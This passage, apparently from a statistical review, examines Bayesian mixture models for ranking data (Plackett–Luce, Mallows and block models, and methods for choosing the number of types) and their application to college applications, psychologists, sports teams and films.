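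Johnson and colleagues chose a yes-or-no indicator over a weight between 0 and 1 because, with weights, different combinations of weights and worths give the same probabilities. For example, halving every weight and squaring every worth leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Bayesian Analysis of Rank Data with Covariates and Heterogeneous Rankers* (2016) does use continuous reliabilities, in a model where each ranker perceives the items' scores with random noise, but that model has only one type of ranker. The same paper's Dirichlet process mixture allows for different opinions but assumes that all rankers are equally reliable.

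The indicator strongly affects the inferred number of types. Johnson (2019), in *Bayesian Modelling and Analysis of Ranked Data*, simulated 40 rankers from a single type, each ordering 20 items, and added 10 random orders. He then fitted an infinite mixture that did not group items, with and without the indicator. The table gives the posterior probability of each number of types.

| Number of types | Indicator, p = 0.5 | Indicator, p = 0.8 | No indicator |
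|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| 7 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 8 or more | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

Without the indicator, the mixture kept the 40 real rankers together but scattered the 10 random ones over several small types, because their orders were inconsistent with one another. Johnson had expected two types, one for the real rankers and one for the random ones. Johnson and colleagues report that spurious types appear even when the items are grouped, unless the model also has the indicator. Grouping the items ought to help, since a type in which all items have the same worth produces random orders.

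The sampler still assigns an uninformative ranker to a type, but the assignment is meaningless because the ranker's list is equally probable under every type. As a result, the ranker usually ends up in the largest type. In another of Johnson's simulations, one random ranker shared a type with each of the 40 real rankers in at least 98.5% of the draws. A co-clustering matrix from this model therefore has to be read alongside the indicators.

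The results are also sensitive to the prior on the indicators. In that simulation, which again had 40 real rankers of one type and 10 random ones, raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 cut the posterior probability of a single type from 0.89 to 0.16 and made two types the most probable number. Johnson recommends against being too confident in the rankers beforehand.

The opposite error is to treat a real minority as uninformative. Johnson simulated 40 informative rankers in three types, of 24, 12 and 4 members. The model gave a probability of 0.68 to two types and only 0.25 to the correct number, three, and it marked the four members of the smallest type as uninformative. Those four were hard to identify because they were indifferent among 16 of the 20 items and their lists looked almost random. A minority whose members had strong opinions and agreed with one another would be easier to find.

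But a single dissenter is unlikely to get their own type, however strong their opinions. If the prior treats the items alike, the average probability of any complete order under a new type is 1/M!, the same as under random ranking, so the order cannot favour either explanation. Among N rankers, a new type has weight αp and random ranking has weight (N − 1 + α)(1 − p). With N = 39, α = 1 and p = 0.75, the odds are 13 to 1 in favour of calling the dissenter uninformative. A ranker the model calls uninformative may therefore be careless, ignorant or just unlike everyone else.

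### Items that a type cannot tell apart

Two items are tied for a type if they have the same worth, so that each member of the type is equally likely to rank either one above the other. If worths are drawn independently from a gamma distribution, exact ties never happen. WAND instead draws the worths of each type from a Dirichlet process, which produces repeated values. The Chinese restaurant rule assigns the items to groups, and all items in a group share one worth drawn from a gamma distribution. With a concentration of 1, nine items form 2.8 groups on average. Each type has its own concentration, so the items can be divided more finely for some types than for others.

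WAND has one Dirichlet process for the types and another inside each type. The nested Dirichlet process, which Rodriguez and others introduced in 2008, has a similar structure, but it suits data with many separate measurements on each unit, such as the test scores of pupils in many schools. It groups schools with the same distribution of scores, and each pupil's score is a separate draw from that distribution.

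With rankings, this would give all the members of a type the same distribution of worths, but each member would draw their own worths from it. If the distribution puts probability 1/3 on a worth of 3 and 2/3 on a worth of 1, one member might draw 3, 1, 1 for A, B and C, and another might draw 1, 1, 3, so they would have different favourites despite belonging to the same type. The groups of tied items would also differ from member to member, and a single ranking cannot show which items are tied, because it puts every item in a different place. Johnson and colleagues therefore draw one set of worths for each type, which all its members share. The model can then learn which items are tied from how often the members disagree about their order.

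Unlike the model of Caron and colleagues, WAND assumes a known, finite list of items, so all types have the same items and need no common root. Without one, however, a small type cannot borrow information from the others.

### Fitting and checking the model

The sampler uses the same exponential waiting times as other Plackett–Luce samplers. To redraw the worth of a group of items for one type of ranker, it counts how often all informative rankers of that type listed those items and adds up the waiting time during which the items were still available to be chosen.

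The sampler reassigns rankers using Neal's Algorithm 8, published in 2000. It takes a ranker out of their type and draws a few candidate types from the prior, two in Johnson's simulations. Each candidate has its own random grouping of the items and a worth for each group. If the ranker was alone in their type, that type serves as one of the candidates. Existing types have their usual weights, and each of the two candidates counts as if it had α/2 members. The sampler then draws one of these types for the ranker and discards any that are left empty.

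The nested version then repeats the procedure on the items within each type. It removes each item from its group and samples a new assignment from the existing groups and three candidate groups with newly drawn worths. The weight of each option now uses the product of the probabilities of the lists from all rankers of that type, so the model combines evidence about ties from many rankers. Finally, the sampler redraws the worths, waits, indicators and concentrations.

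Johnson and colleagues also propose a check on the fit. For each ranker, they compute the probability of every possible ranking under that ranker's type and indicator, averaged over the draws. They then calculate the share of possible rankings that are no more probable than the ranker's own. A low share means the ranking is surprising under the model. Nine items have 362,880 complete orders, which is about the limit for this calculation. For longer lists, they compare the observed ranking only with rankings simulated from the model.

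This check is lenient because each ranker's own list has already influenced their type and indicator. A ranker whom the model marks as uninformative in every draw also passes automatically, since all rankings are then equally probable. The check can therefore reveal a badly fitting model but not confirm that setting those rankers aside was correct.

### Psychologists and basketball teams

In 1968, 39 psychologists at the university in Nijmegen ranked nine fields of psychology by how appropriate they were to their own work. With p = 0.75, Johnson and colleagues found posterior probabilities of 0.43 for two types, 0.33 for three and 0.16 for four. A single type had almost no support. Assuming two types, the fields fell into these groups:

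| Type | Groups of fields, most preferred first | Average worths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | experimental, mathematical; testing, physiological, industrial; educational, social, clinical; cultural | 3.02; 0.72; 0.22; 0.06 |
| 2 | social, educational, clinical, mathematical; cultural, industrial, experimental, testing; physiological | 1.96; 0.82; 0.12 |

Given these average worths, a member of the first type ranks experimental psychology above clinical with probability 0.93, and a member of the second does so with probability 0.29. Mathematical psychology is in the top group of both types. The two types need seven worths in total, compared with 18 in a mixture that does not group items.

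The broad division between quantitative and qualitative psychologists is well supported. Earlier analyses using different methods also found it, and it persisted when Johnson and colleagues varied p between 0.65 and 0.85. The check found no badly fitting rankings, since even the most surprising one was more probable than about 65% of the possible orders. The number of types is much less certain, because the model assigns more than half of the probability to numbers other than two.

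The second dataset covers the 30 National Basketball Association teams in the 2011/12 season. Six professional news agencies ranked every team, and 28 amateurs listed their top eight. The amateurs described themselves as avid fans, fans, infrequent watchers or not interested. Johnson and colleagues set p at 0.9 for the professionals and lowered it in steps to 0.1 for those not interested. The posterior probability was 0.80 for two types and 0.17 for three.

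One type contained all six professionals, five of the six avid fans and one other fan. The second had 14 members, most of them infrequent watchers or fans. The model marked most of the remaining eight rankers as uninformative. Both types ranked the Miami Heat first, followed by the Thunder and the Bulls in the first type and the Lakers and the Celtics in the second. The first type also divided the teams more finely, into about 8.9 groups on average compared with 4.6 for the second.

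These two types probably differ more in knowledge than in taste. The less attentive amateurs favoured two famous teams and ranked the Thunder only eleventh. The indicator did not set them aside, because their lists were far from random and tended to agree with one another. An indicator of this kind can detect random answers but not a misconception that many rankers share.

The single most probable grouping is a poor summary of this analysis, since it appeared in only 60 of 10,000 draws. Johnson and colleagues instead built a tree from the co-clustering matrix. They started with each ranker alone and repeatedly merged the two closest groups, measuring the distance between groups by the two members, one from each group, least likely to share a type.

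### Grouping only the items

*The Bradley-Terry Stochastic Block Model* (Santi and Friel, 2025) groups the items being compared into blocks and has no types of judge. All items in a block have the same worth, so two items in the same block each have a probability of 1/2 of beating the other. Comparisons between blocks follow the Bradley–Terry model. In *Bayesian Rank-Clustering*, Pearce and Erosheva (2024) also object to giving every item a unique rank, and they use a prior that can make nearby worths equal.

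The stochastic block model infers the number of blocks using Gnedin's prior. With n items and parameter γ, the prior probability of a single block is nγ/(n − 1 + γ), and the expected number of blocks is

Γ(n + 1) Γ(1 + γ) / Γ(n + γ),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Santi and Friel set γ = 0.8 and study 105 tennis players at a time. The prior probability of a single block is then 0.80 and the expected number is about 2.4. The standard deviation is nearly 7, so the prior favours few blocks but still allows for many. A Gibbs sampler moves one player at a time and averages over the unknown worth of a new block exactly, so it does not need Neal's candidates.

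They fitted the model separately to each of 23 seasons of men's professional tennis, from 2000/01 to 2022/23. The most probable number of blocks was three or four in every season, but its probability exceeded one half in only seven. The top block shrank in the mid-2000s, when Federer, Nadal, Djokovic and Murray came to dominate, and grew again after 2018. In 2017/18, the representative grouping had three blocks, with only Nadal and Federer in the top one. The block model predicted held-out results better than the ordinary Bradley–Terry model in all 23 seasons, and by more than one standard error in 87% of them, so many differences between individual players' estimated worths were evidently noise.

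Grouping items cannot replace grouping rankers. If half the rankers order three items A, B, C and the other half order them C, B, A, the stochastic block model would tend to put all three items in one block, as if every ranker were indifferent among them. WAND could separate the two types of ranker because it treats each ranker's list as a unit.

The latent block model of Santi and colleagues groups rankers and items at the same time, but uses one grouping of the items for all types of ranker, which makes the types easier to compare. In the tumour data, it found 19 types of sample and 259 blocks of genes. The same block of ten genes had the highest worth in two of the types, one made up mainly of lung cancers and the other mainly of head-and-neck cancers. With WAND, each type would have its own groups of genes, and an analyst would have to look for the overlap afterwards.

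A shared grouping can also need more worths, because items can be in the same block only if every type treats them as equal. For the psychologists, the two WAND groupings tie only two sets of fields in both types: testing with industrial, and educational with social and clinical. A shared grouping that kept all the other distinctions would have six blocks, and so 12 worths across the two types, compared with WAND's seven.

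## Infinite mixtures of Mallows models

A Mallows model can replace Plackett–Luce in an infinite mixture. Each type then has a central ranking and a precision instead of a worth for every item. To reassign a ranker, the sampler still needs the probability of their list under each existing type and its average probability under a new one. The first depends on the normalizing constant Z. Written out directly, both Z and the average for a new type are sums over all possible orders, and 20 items have about 2.4 × 10^18 orders. Meilă and Chen (2010), in *Dirichlet Process Mixtures of Generalized Mallows Models*, found a way to avoid both sums.

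### One precision for each position

The generalized Mallows model breaks a ranking into stages, much as Plackett–Luce does. At stage j, the ranker picks an item for place j from those remaining. Let s_j be the number of remaining items that the central ranking places ahead of the one picked. For example, if the central ranking is A, B, C, D and a ranker gives C, A, D, B, then s_1 = 2 because the ranker passes over A and B to pick C. Next, the ranker picks A, the highest item left, so s_2 = 0, and then passes over B to pick D, so s_3 = 1. The s_j sum to the Kendall distance between the two rankings, which here is 3.

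Each stage has its own precision θ_j, and the probability of passing over k items is proportional to e^(−kθ_j). For n items this gives

P(r) = exp(−θ_1 s_1 − … − θ_(n−1) s_(n−1)) / (ψ_1 ψ_2 … ψ_(n−1)),
ψ_j = 1 + e^(−θ_j) + e^(−2θ_j) + … + e^(−(n−j)θ_j).

The normalizing constant is now a product of short sums, with only 209 terms in total for 20 items. If all the precisions are equal, the model is the ordinary Mallows model with the Kendall distance.

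For example, with four items and unequal precisions θ_1 = 2 and θ_3 = 0.1, a member of a type ranks the type's top item first with probability 0.86 but orders the last two items as the central ranking does with probability only 0.52.

The staged form also makes top-t lists easy to handle. Each s_j refers to the ranker's own jth pick, so the product stops after t factors and the sampler does not have to fill in the missing places. A variant instead takes the items in the order of the central ranking and counts, for each item, how many items below it in that ranking the ranker put ahead of it. When the precisions are unequal, this variant is a different model and has no such shortcut for top-t lists.

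### The probability of a ranking under a new type

Before anyone joins a type, its central ranking is equally likely to be any of the n! orders. Meilă and Chen prove that a top-t list then has average probability

(n − t)!/n!

under the new type, whatever the prior on the precisions.

This follows from summing over the central rankings with the precisions held fixed. Each s_j takes every integer value from 0 to n − j, and each combination of s_1, …, s_t comes from exactly (n − t)! central rankings. The sum of exp(−θ_1 s_1 − … − θ_t s_t) over all central rankings is therefore (n − t)! ψ_1 ψ_2 … ψ_t. The ψ's cancel with the normalizing constant, and dividing by n!, the number of equally likely central rankings, leaves (n − t)!/n!. This value doesn't depend on the precisions, so it stays the same after averaging over them.

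More generally, the formula holds for any prior that treats all items alike, because relabelling the items then cannot change the average probability of a ranking. Relabelling can turn any complete ranking into any other, so each of the n! rankings must have average probability 1/n!. A top-t list is compatible with (n − t)! complete rankings, so its average probability is (n − t)!/n!.

This argument does not depend on the Mallows form, so it also applies to Plackett–Luce models with exchangeable worths, meaning that their joint prior stays the same when the items swap labels. It does not apply to the mixture that Caron and colleagues built for the Irish applications, because their common root makes some items popular in every new type. It also does not apply when a ranker supplies several separate rankings or independent Bradley–Terry comparisons, because symmetry fixes the average probability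 of each individual answer but not the average joint probability of all the answers.

Suppose there are four items, α = 1, and one existing type with nine members, every precision equal to 1, and a normalizing constant of 3.193. For any complete ranking, a new type has weight 1 × 1/24 ≈ 0.042, and the existing type has weight 9 times the ranking's probability under that type.

| Kendall distance from the centre | Probability under the existing type | Weight of the existing type | Probability of opening a new type |
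|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.313 | 2.818 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.115 | 1.037 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.140 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 0.019 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.86 |

A ranker who nearly reverses the central order will probably start a new type, while one who swaps two neighbours almost certainly will not. Shorter lists give weaker evidence. If the central ranking is A, B, C, D, a ranker who gives D, C, B, A starts a new type with probability 0.86. If the ranker gives only a first choice, D, the probability falls to 0.46.

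### Slice-Gibbs and Beta-Gibbs

After reassigning the rankers, the sampler redraws each type's central ranking and precisions. Meilă and Chen propose two ways to do this. The first, Slice-Gibbs, alternates between redrawing the central ranking and redrawing the precisions, ten times for each type in every sweep.

The sampler builds the central ranking from the top. For each item, it finds every time a member picked something else while that item was still available, and adds up the precisions of those stages. If the total is c, the item takes first place with probability proportional to e^(−c). The sampler then repeats the calculation for the remaining items.

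This draw is in general only approximate, although Meilă and Chen present it as exact. It ignores how well the members agree about the items still to be placed. Suppose a type has two members, who ranked the items A, B, C and B, A, C, and all precisions are 1. The procedure puts C first with probability 0.024, but the correct posterior probability is 0.016.

Given the central ranking, each precision has its own posterior distribution, with a single peak but no standard form. Slice-Gibbs draws from it by slice sampling, which picks a random height below the density curve at the current value, then a random point where the curve is above that height.

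The second sampler, Beta-Gibbs, avoids most of these draws by treating the number of items as infinite. Each ψ_j then becomes 1/(1 − e^(−θ_j)), and with a suitable prior e^(−θ_j) has a beta distribution, so a simple formula can average over the precisions. Let N be the number of a type's members who ranked at least j items, and S the total of their s_j. With the prior that Meilă and Chen used in their simulations, a new member picks the highest remaining item at stage j with probability

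(N + 2)/(N + S + 3).

If nine members passed over five items in total at that stage, the probability is 11/17, or about 0.65. Beta-Gibbs reassigns rankers using products of such probabilities, so a type's fit to a ranker no longer depends on one random draw of the type's precisions.

Meilă and Chen compared the samplers on four simulated designs, each with 20 items and ten types of 500 rankers. The rankers gave either their top ten items or a complete ranking. The precisions either were 1 at every position or fell steadily from 1.5 at the top. Every run started from 20 random types. On average over ten runs, Beta-Gibbs approached the true grouping much faster in all four designs, and each of its sweeps usually took less time. It was faster even with complete rankings, although it treats the number of remaining items as infinite, which is least accurate at the last stages, when few remain.

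The approximation is also poor for small types whose members disagree. In these cases, Beta-Gibbs overestimates the precisions lower down the list and makes rankers too likely to join a small type. It may therefore keep small types that an exact sampler would remove, and so overestimate the number of types.

A further simulation compared the infinite mixture with two other nonparametric methods. It used between 100 and 10,000 rankers of three types, each listing their top five of 12 items. Kernel density estimation places a small Mallows distribution around every observed ranking and averages these distributions. The mean-shift method repeatedly moves each ranking towards similar ones until they merge into groups. The infinite mixture gave held-out rankings almost the same probability as the true model did, and clearly outperformed both other methods. The mean-shift method sometimes grouped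 the training data better than the infinite mixture, but it assigned new rankers to groups poorly.

Besides the Irish college applications, Meilă and Chen analysed Jester, a collection of ratings of 100 jokes. They kept the 70 jokes with the most ratings and each ranker's top five, fitted the models to between 100 and 3,000 rankings, and tested them on another 3,000. The infinite mixture gave the test rankings a higher probability than kernel density estimation did at every kernel width they tried.

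The infinite mixture found between four and nine types in ten trials, with precisions between 0.03 and 0.06. These types are very loose, since only 3% to 6% of a type's members would put its top joke first, compared with 1.4% if they chose at random. The comparison did not include a finite mixture, so it supports having several types but gives little evidence about whether an infinite mixture chooses their number well.

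### Other distances and incomplete rankings

Both samplers depend on the Kendall distance. *Bayesian nonparametric Mallows model for clustering preference data* (Zuccato, Vinciotti and Vitelli, 2026) presents an infinite mixture that accepts any right-invariant distance, meaning one that does not change when the items are relabelled.

The choice of distance determines how a large disagreement about one item compares with small disagreements about several. Suppose one ranker moves the first of four items to last place, and another swaps the first two items and also the last two. Their Kendall distances from the centre are 3 and 2, and their Spearman distances are 12 and 4. An analyst who considers one large displacement much worse than a few swaps would therefore prefer Spearman's distance.

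This freedom has two drawbacks. Each type has a single precision, so its members cannot agree more closely about the top of the list than about the bottom. The normalizing constant can also be hard to compute. *BayesMallows* (Sørensen, Crispino and colleagues, 2019) describes an R package that has exact constants for up to 50 items with the footrule distance and up to 14 with Spearman's distance. Beyond those limits, the package uses approximations.

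Vitelli and colleagues found that such approximations hardly affect the estimated central ranking of a single population. The approximations could do more harm in a mixture, because types with different precisions have different normalizing constants, and an error in one type's constant changes the odds that a ranker is assigned to that type.

The 2026 model extends the finite mixture of Vitelli and colleagues, which the BayesMallows package implements. The 2026 model's sampler gives a new type the weight α/n!, by the symmetry argument above. When a ranker is assigned to a new type, the sampler draws the precision from its prior, since one ranking contains no information about how much the members of a type will differ. It then draws the central ranking from a Mallows model centred on that ranker's ranking.

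For types that already have members, the sampler proposes a small change to the central ranking by moving one item and shifting those in between. It always accepts a change that brings the central ranking closer to the members' lists overall, and it sometimes accepts one that does not. (A small correction allows for some changes being easier to propose than to reverse.)

The sampler can be slow to separate types. In a demonstration with 200 rankers in four types, it first settled on two types of about equal size and took roughly 25,000 iterations to reach four. The estimated sizes were then 98, 41, 31 and 30, compared with true sizes of 98, 37, 36 and 29.

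If a ranking is incomplete, the sampler fills in the rest and keeps revising it. For a top-t list, it proposes a random order for the unlisted items. For paired comparisons, it moves one item at a time within the limits set by the ranker's answers. If the current complete ranking is at distance d from the type's centre and the proposed one at distance d′, the sampler accepts the proposal with probability

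min(1, exp(−θ(d′ − d))).

Each ranker therefore has their own distribution over complete rankings, and the model can predict both that person's missing preferences and the consensus of their type.

Each ranker's comparisons must be transitive. If a ranker prefers A to B and B to C, the model infers that they prefer A to C, and no complete ranking fits someone who also reported preferring C to A. Such inferences can add a lot of information. Vitelli and colleagues asked 60 people to each compare 25 random pairs from 15 photographs of beaches. Sørensen and colleagues report that the 1,442 answers expand to 2,921 comparisons once the implied ones are included.

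But nine of the 60 people gave at least one inconsistent set of answers, and Vitelli and colleagues had to drop those answers. The BayesMallows package can keep them by assuming that each answer has some chance, below one half, of being a mistake. The infinite mixture makes no such assumption, although it presumably could.

### Choosing the number of types

Vitelli and colleagues choose the number of types K in their finite mixture by fitting the model for a range of values and plotting the total distance between the rankers and the centres of their types. This distance tends to fall as K grows, so they look for an elbow, a point after which it falls much more slowly.

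The elbow used to choose the number of types is often hard to see. Vitelli and colleagues placed it at six for a survey in which 5,000 people ranked ten kinds of sushi. Sørensen and colleagues later analysed the same data with corrected code, described the result as not clear-cut, and chose five.

In data from 6,004 MovieLens users on 200 films, Vitelli and colleagues saw possible elbows at 5 and 11 types. They chose five after testing how well each option predicted a comparison held out from each user's data. The median predicted probability of the correct answer was 0.82 with five types and 0.80 with eleven.

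Predictive accuracy is not a reliable way to choose K either. In one of their simulations, 200 rankers, divided among three types, each compared about 20 of the 105 possible pairs of items. The model predicted 75% of the missing preferences correctly with one type, 79.1% with three and 79.0% with five. Comparing accuracy can therefore indicate that there is more than one type without showing how many there are.

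Zuccato and colleagues tested whether the infinite mixture does better than the elbow plot. They simulated 60 datasets, each with 30 items and 100 rankers divided into types of 50, 25 and 25. In half of the datasets, the rankers listed only their top items, eight on average. In the other half, they compared about 30 of the 435 possible pairs, chosen at random. For the infinite mixture, Zuccato and colleagues computed the co-clustering matrix and took the grouping that best represented it. For the finite mixture, they looked for an elbow among fits with two to six types.

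| Result | Top lists (30 datasets) | Paired comparisons (30 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite mixture: right number of types | 28 (93%) | 26 (87%) |
| Elbow plot: right number | 17 (57%) | 10 (33%) |
| Elbow plot: wrong number | 7 | 11 |
| Elbow plot: no clear answer | 6 | 9 |

Even without the unclear cases, the elbow plot was right only 71% of the time for the top lists and 48% for the comparisons. The infinite mixture also grouped rankers about as accurately as a finite mixture with the number of types fixed beforehand. Zuccato and colleagues compared the two on the 54 datasets where the infinite mixture found three types, setting the finite mixture to three. They measured accuracy with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect grouping and about 0 for a random one. With top lists, the infinite mixture averaged 0.853 and the finite one 0.850. With comparisons, the averages were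 0.792 and 0.791. The two methods put about three rankers in a hundred in different groups.

This is good evidence that the infinite mixture can recover types that are far apart, as these were. One central ranking was the exact reverse of another, and the third moved the bottom half of the list to the top. It is much weaker evidence that infinite mixtures are better than finite ones at finding the number of types, because an elbow plot is easy to beat.

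A stronger baseline would use a criterion that explicitly penalizes extra types. Crispino, Mollica and Modugno (2024), in *MSmix*, describe a package that fits finite Mallows mixtures by EM, using Spearman's distance, and chooses K by BIC. For 99 Italian startups that ranked seven features of a resilient company, the BIC was 1442.7 with three types and 1444.2 with four. Lower is better, so three types is the choice under BIC, though by a small margin. The package accepts partial rankings, so it would be a natural baseline for the datasets of top lists.

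Such a comparison might well favour the finite mixture, as Mollica and Tardella's simulations with Plackett–Luce models did.

The results may also depend on the concentration α. Zuccato and colleagues fixed it at 0.025 in the simulations without giving a reason. For 100 rankers, the prior expected number of types is then 1.13. The prior probability is 0.88 for one type, 0.11 for two and 0.007 for three.

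Finding three types despite such a prior means the data contained strong evidence for them. But a low α also makes spurious types less likely. In the four-item example above, reducing α from 1 to 0.025 lowers the probability that the ranker at distance 5 opens a new type from 0.69 to 0.05. Zuccato and colleagues warn that the posterior often contains too many types, especially when α is large. With α = 1, the prior mean for 100 rankers would be 5.2 types, and the success rate might have been quite different. A fairer test would put a prior on α, or at least repeat the simulations with several values.

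### Two types of film viewer

Zuccato and colleagues also applied their model to a smaller sample from MovieLens, with 206 users and 50 films. They converted each user's ratings into comparisons, so that a film with five stars beats one with three. Based on the elbow plot for the finite mixture, 2, 6 and 8 types all looked reasonable. The infinite mixture gave two types a posterior probability of about 98%.

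Here α was 0.007, again without explanation. This value gives a prior mean of 1.04 types and a prior probability of 0.96 for a single type. The data evidently favoured two types over one, but it is less clear that they ruled out a third, because the prior made each additional type so unlikely.

Zuccato and colleagues claim, as one advantage of the infinite mixture, that it removes subjective judgement from the choice of the number of types. In this analysis, however, their standard method for extracting a grouping from the co-clustering matrix failed to find two meaningful groups, although two blocks were clearly visible in the matrix. They then tried two other clustering methods, which disagreed about 8 of the 206 users, and arbitrarily chose one method's grouping. The resulting types had 124 and 82 members, with average ages of 32.1 and 26.0. About 30% of the larger type were women, compared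 with 12% of the smaller.

To test the predictions, Zuccato and colleagues withheld one comparison from each user. The mean probability of the correct answer was 0.68 for both the infinite mixture and a finite mixture with two types, and the medians were 0.71 and 0.70. The similarity is unsurprising, since both models used essentially two types. They do not report a result for a single Mallows model, so it is unclear how much dividing the users into types improved the predictions.

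## Three analyses of the same college applications

Nobody knows the true types of real people, so it is useful to check whether these methods find similar types in the same data. The Irish college applications allow this check because researchers have fitted a finite mixture and both kinds of infinite mixture to them. In 2000, 53,757 applicants ranked up to ten of 533 degree programmes at 35 institutions. Each programme is a subject at a particular college, so a list can reflect an interest in a subject, a preference for a place, or both. Caron and colleagues print two lists that show the difference. One starts with medicine in Dublin, Galway and Cork and continues with physiotherapy and other mostly health-related programmes. The other starts with primary teaching in Limerick, followed by law, European studies, French and arts, all at University College Cork.

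In *Analysis of Irish third-level college applications data*, Gormley and Murphy (2006) fitted finite mixtures of Plackett–Luce models by maximum likelihood and chose the number of types by BIC. They found around 20 types, according to *Preferences in college applications* by Ali, Murphy and colleagues.

Meilă and Chen used their infinite mixture of generalized Mallows models, with the concentration α fixed at 100. They ran the sampler four times, for 500 sweeps each, and found 23 to 27 types that each held at least 1% of the applicants. One run had 177 types in all, 114 of them with a single applicant. Ali and colleagues applied the same model and sampler, again with α = 100, and analysed the types in the final sweep.

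Caron and colleagues inferred α together with the other parameters of their infinite mixture of Plackett–Luce models. Their sampler sorted the applicants into about 35 types. In the single grouping they chose to summarize the results, 26 types had more than ten members.

| Analysis | Model | Number of types | Largest type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gormley and Murphy | Finite Plackett–Luce, K chosen by BIC | around 20 | – |
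| Meilă and Chen | Infinite Mallows, α = 100 | 177 in one run, 27 with at least 1% of applicants | 8.1% of applicants |
| Ali and colleagues | Infinite Mallows, α = 100 | 164, of which 33 had at least nine members | 4,536 applicants |
| Caron and colleagues | Infinite Plackett–Luce, α inferred | about 35, of which 25 had at least 1% of applicants | 3,325 applicants (6.2%) |

### Subject and place

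In all the analyses, applicants divide by subject and by place. In the three main ones, people who apply for computing in Dublin also form a different type from those who apply for it elsewhere. These two types have 2,225 and 2,803 members in the analysis by Caron and colleagues.

Some types are defined by place alone. Caron and colleagues found one each for Cork, Galway and Limerick. The ten most popular programmes in the Cork type are all at two Cork colleges, but they include arts, computer science, commerce, law and biology.

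The analyses agree less about the details. Meilă and Chen found separate types for business in Dublin and business elsewhere, a split that Gormley and Murphy had noticed only as a tendency. Caron and colleagues found three types for business in Dublin, one leaning towards marketing and one towards finance. Ali and colleagues' largest type combines computing with engineering, even though they used the same model and concentration as Meilă and Chen. Nobody has compared the groupings applicant by applicant, so it is unclear how many applicants types with similar labels share.

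Caron and colleagues' co-clustering matrix shows that most types are well separated. The clearest exceptions are two arts types, since many applicants could belong to either. One is for degrees in which students choose a major later, and the other is for degrees in which they must choose it when applying.

Ali and colleagues did not use gender to form the types, but men made up 85% of the type for engineering outside Dublin and 13% of the type for arts and social science. This difference is some outside evidence that the division by subject is meaningful, although any grouping that roughly followed subjects would show a similar pattern. It can't show whether business in Dublin is one type or three.

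Types also differ in how widely their members' choices are spread. In Caron and colleagues' teaching type, three programmes for primary teachers in Dublin account for 56% of first choices, compared with 23% for the top three programmes in the type for computing outside Dublin. Meilă and Chen found from the precisions of their Mallows types that agreement is strongest at the top of the list and falls steadily further down. In small types, agreement starts higher but drops faster, perhaps because an applicant with a specialized interest soon runs out of relevant programmes.

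### Do applicants chase prestige?

Many people in Ireland believe that applicants choose prestigious programmes over subjects that interest them. Colleges admit applicants mainly by their points in the school-leaving examination, and the public often treats the points needed for a programme as a measure of its prestige. (They also depend on how many places the programme has.)

Caron and colleagues reasoned that if many applicants were chasing prestige, there should be a type of applicant who lists both medicine and law, since both need very high points. They found no such type. Medicine had its own type of 1,701 applicants, and law had a separate one of 1,273.

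This is good evidence that prestige is not the main motive of any large group. But the test would miss an applicant who wants to study medicine and picks the most prestigious medical school. It could also miss a small group of prestige seekers, because all but one of the 26 types had more than 1,200 members.

The other analyses are less reassuring. Gormley and Murphy reported evidence of a "points race" for high-profile programmes, and Ali and colleagues found some types that mix high-points programmes from different subjects. McNicholas (2007), in *Association rule analysis of CAO data*, studied the same question by looking for programmes that tend to appear on the same lists. Caron and colleagues cite both his results and Gormley and Murphy's as agreeing that subject and place matter most. That is compatible with a points race, since prestige could have some influence without being the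 main factor.

Ali and colleagues also found that, across all applicants, the average points requirement clearly falls from the first choice to the tenth, as it would if people ranked programmes by prestige. Along the central ranking of each type, however, the requirement goes up and down. They call this a Simpson's paradox, meaning that a pattern in the whole population disappears within its groups. The comparison is not quite fair, because it sets an average over thousands of lists against a single ranking for each type. The average requirement could fall steadily within a type even if the requirement along its central ranking did not. To test for the paradox, they would need to calculate the average at each place separately for each type.

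Another, simpler explanation for the overall fall is that many applicants add programmes with low requirements as insurance. *Gender Differences in College Applications* (Delaney and Devereux, 2020) studied Irish applicants from 2015 to 2017, who had to apply before they knew their examination results. The system gives each applicant the highest programme on their list for which they have enough points. On average, applicants listed five programmes with requirements comfortably below the points they achieved. If applicants in 2000 did the same, requirements would fall down the list even if nobody cared about prestige.

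The types may reflect applicants' expected points as well as their tastes. Applicants have no reason to misstate the order of the programmes they list, but because they can list only ten, they may leave out a programme they would love in favour of one they are likely to get. Two applicants with the same tastes but different expected points can therefore submit different lists, and a mixture may put them in different types.

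### Why the counts differ

Much of the difference comes from which types the researchers counted. In the run with 177 types, 63 had at least two members, 35 had at least 54, and 27 had at least 538 (1% of the applicants). The 35 largest types held at least about 97% of the applicants. The same grouping of applicants could therefore be reported as 27, 35, 63 or 177 types, depending on the minimum size counted.

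The infinite mixtures agree fairly well if we count only types with at least 1% of applicants. Meilă and Chen found 23 to 27 such types and Caron and colleagues found 25, both close to Gormley and Murphy's 20 or so. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Meilă and Chen chose their settings to make the comparison with Gormley and Murphy easier. They set α to 100 and gave the prior on the precisions as much weight as 100 applicants, both to get a finer grouping.

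The concentration parameter α mostly affects the small types. With α = 100, the prior expected number of types among 53,757 applicants is about 630, far more than were inferred from the data. Raising α from 4 to 100 makes the odds of opening a new type 25 times higher for any given applicant. That is seldom enough to move an applicant who fits an existing type well, since the probability of a ten-programme list can differ between types by a factor of millions. The increase matters for applicants with unusual lists, and only 114 of them are needed to produce the 114 single-member types.

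Caron and colleagues inferred an α between 2 and 5, for which the prior expected number of types is between 21 and 47. Their sampler updates α using only the number of types currently occupied, so this range is not separate evidence for about 35 types.

BIC has the opposite effect, because it makes small types too expensive. Each additional Plackett–Luce type for 533 programmes adds 532 free worths and one share. With this many applicants, BIC accepts the type only if it raises the log-likelihood by about

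533 × ½ log(53,757) ≈ 2,900.

If the existing types predicted some applicants' ten-programme lists no better than chance and a new type predicted them perfectly, the log-likelihood would rise by about 63 per applicant. Even then, adding the new type would improve BIC only if there were at least 47 such applicants. With a more realistic gain of 5 per applicant, which makes each list about 150 times more probable, the group would need about 580 applicants, or just over 1% of the total.

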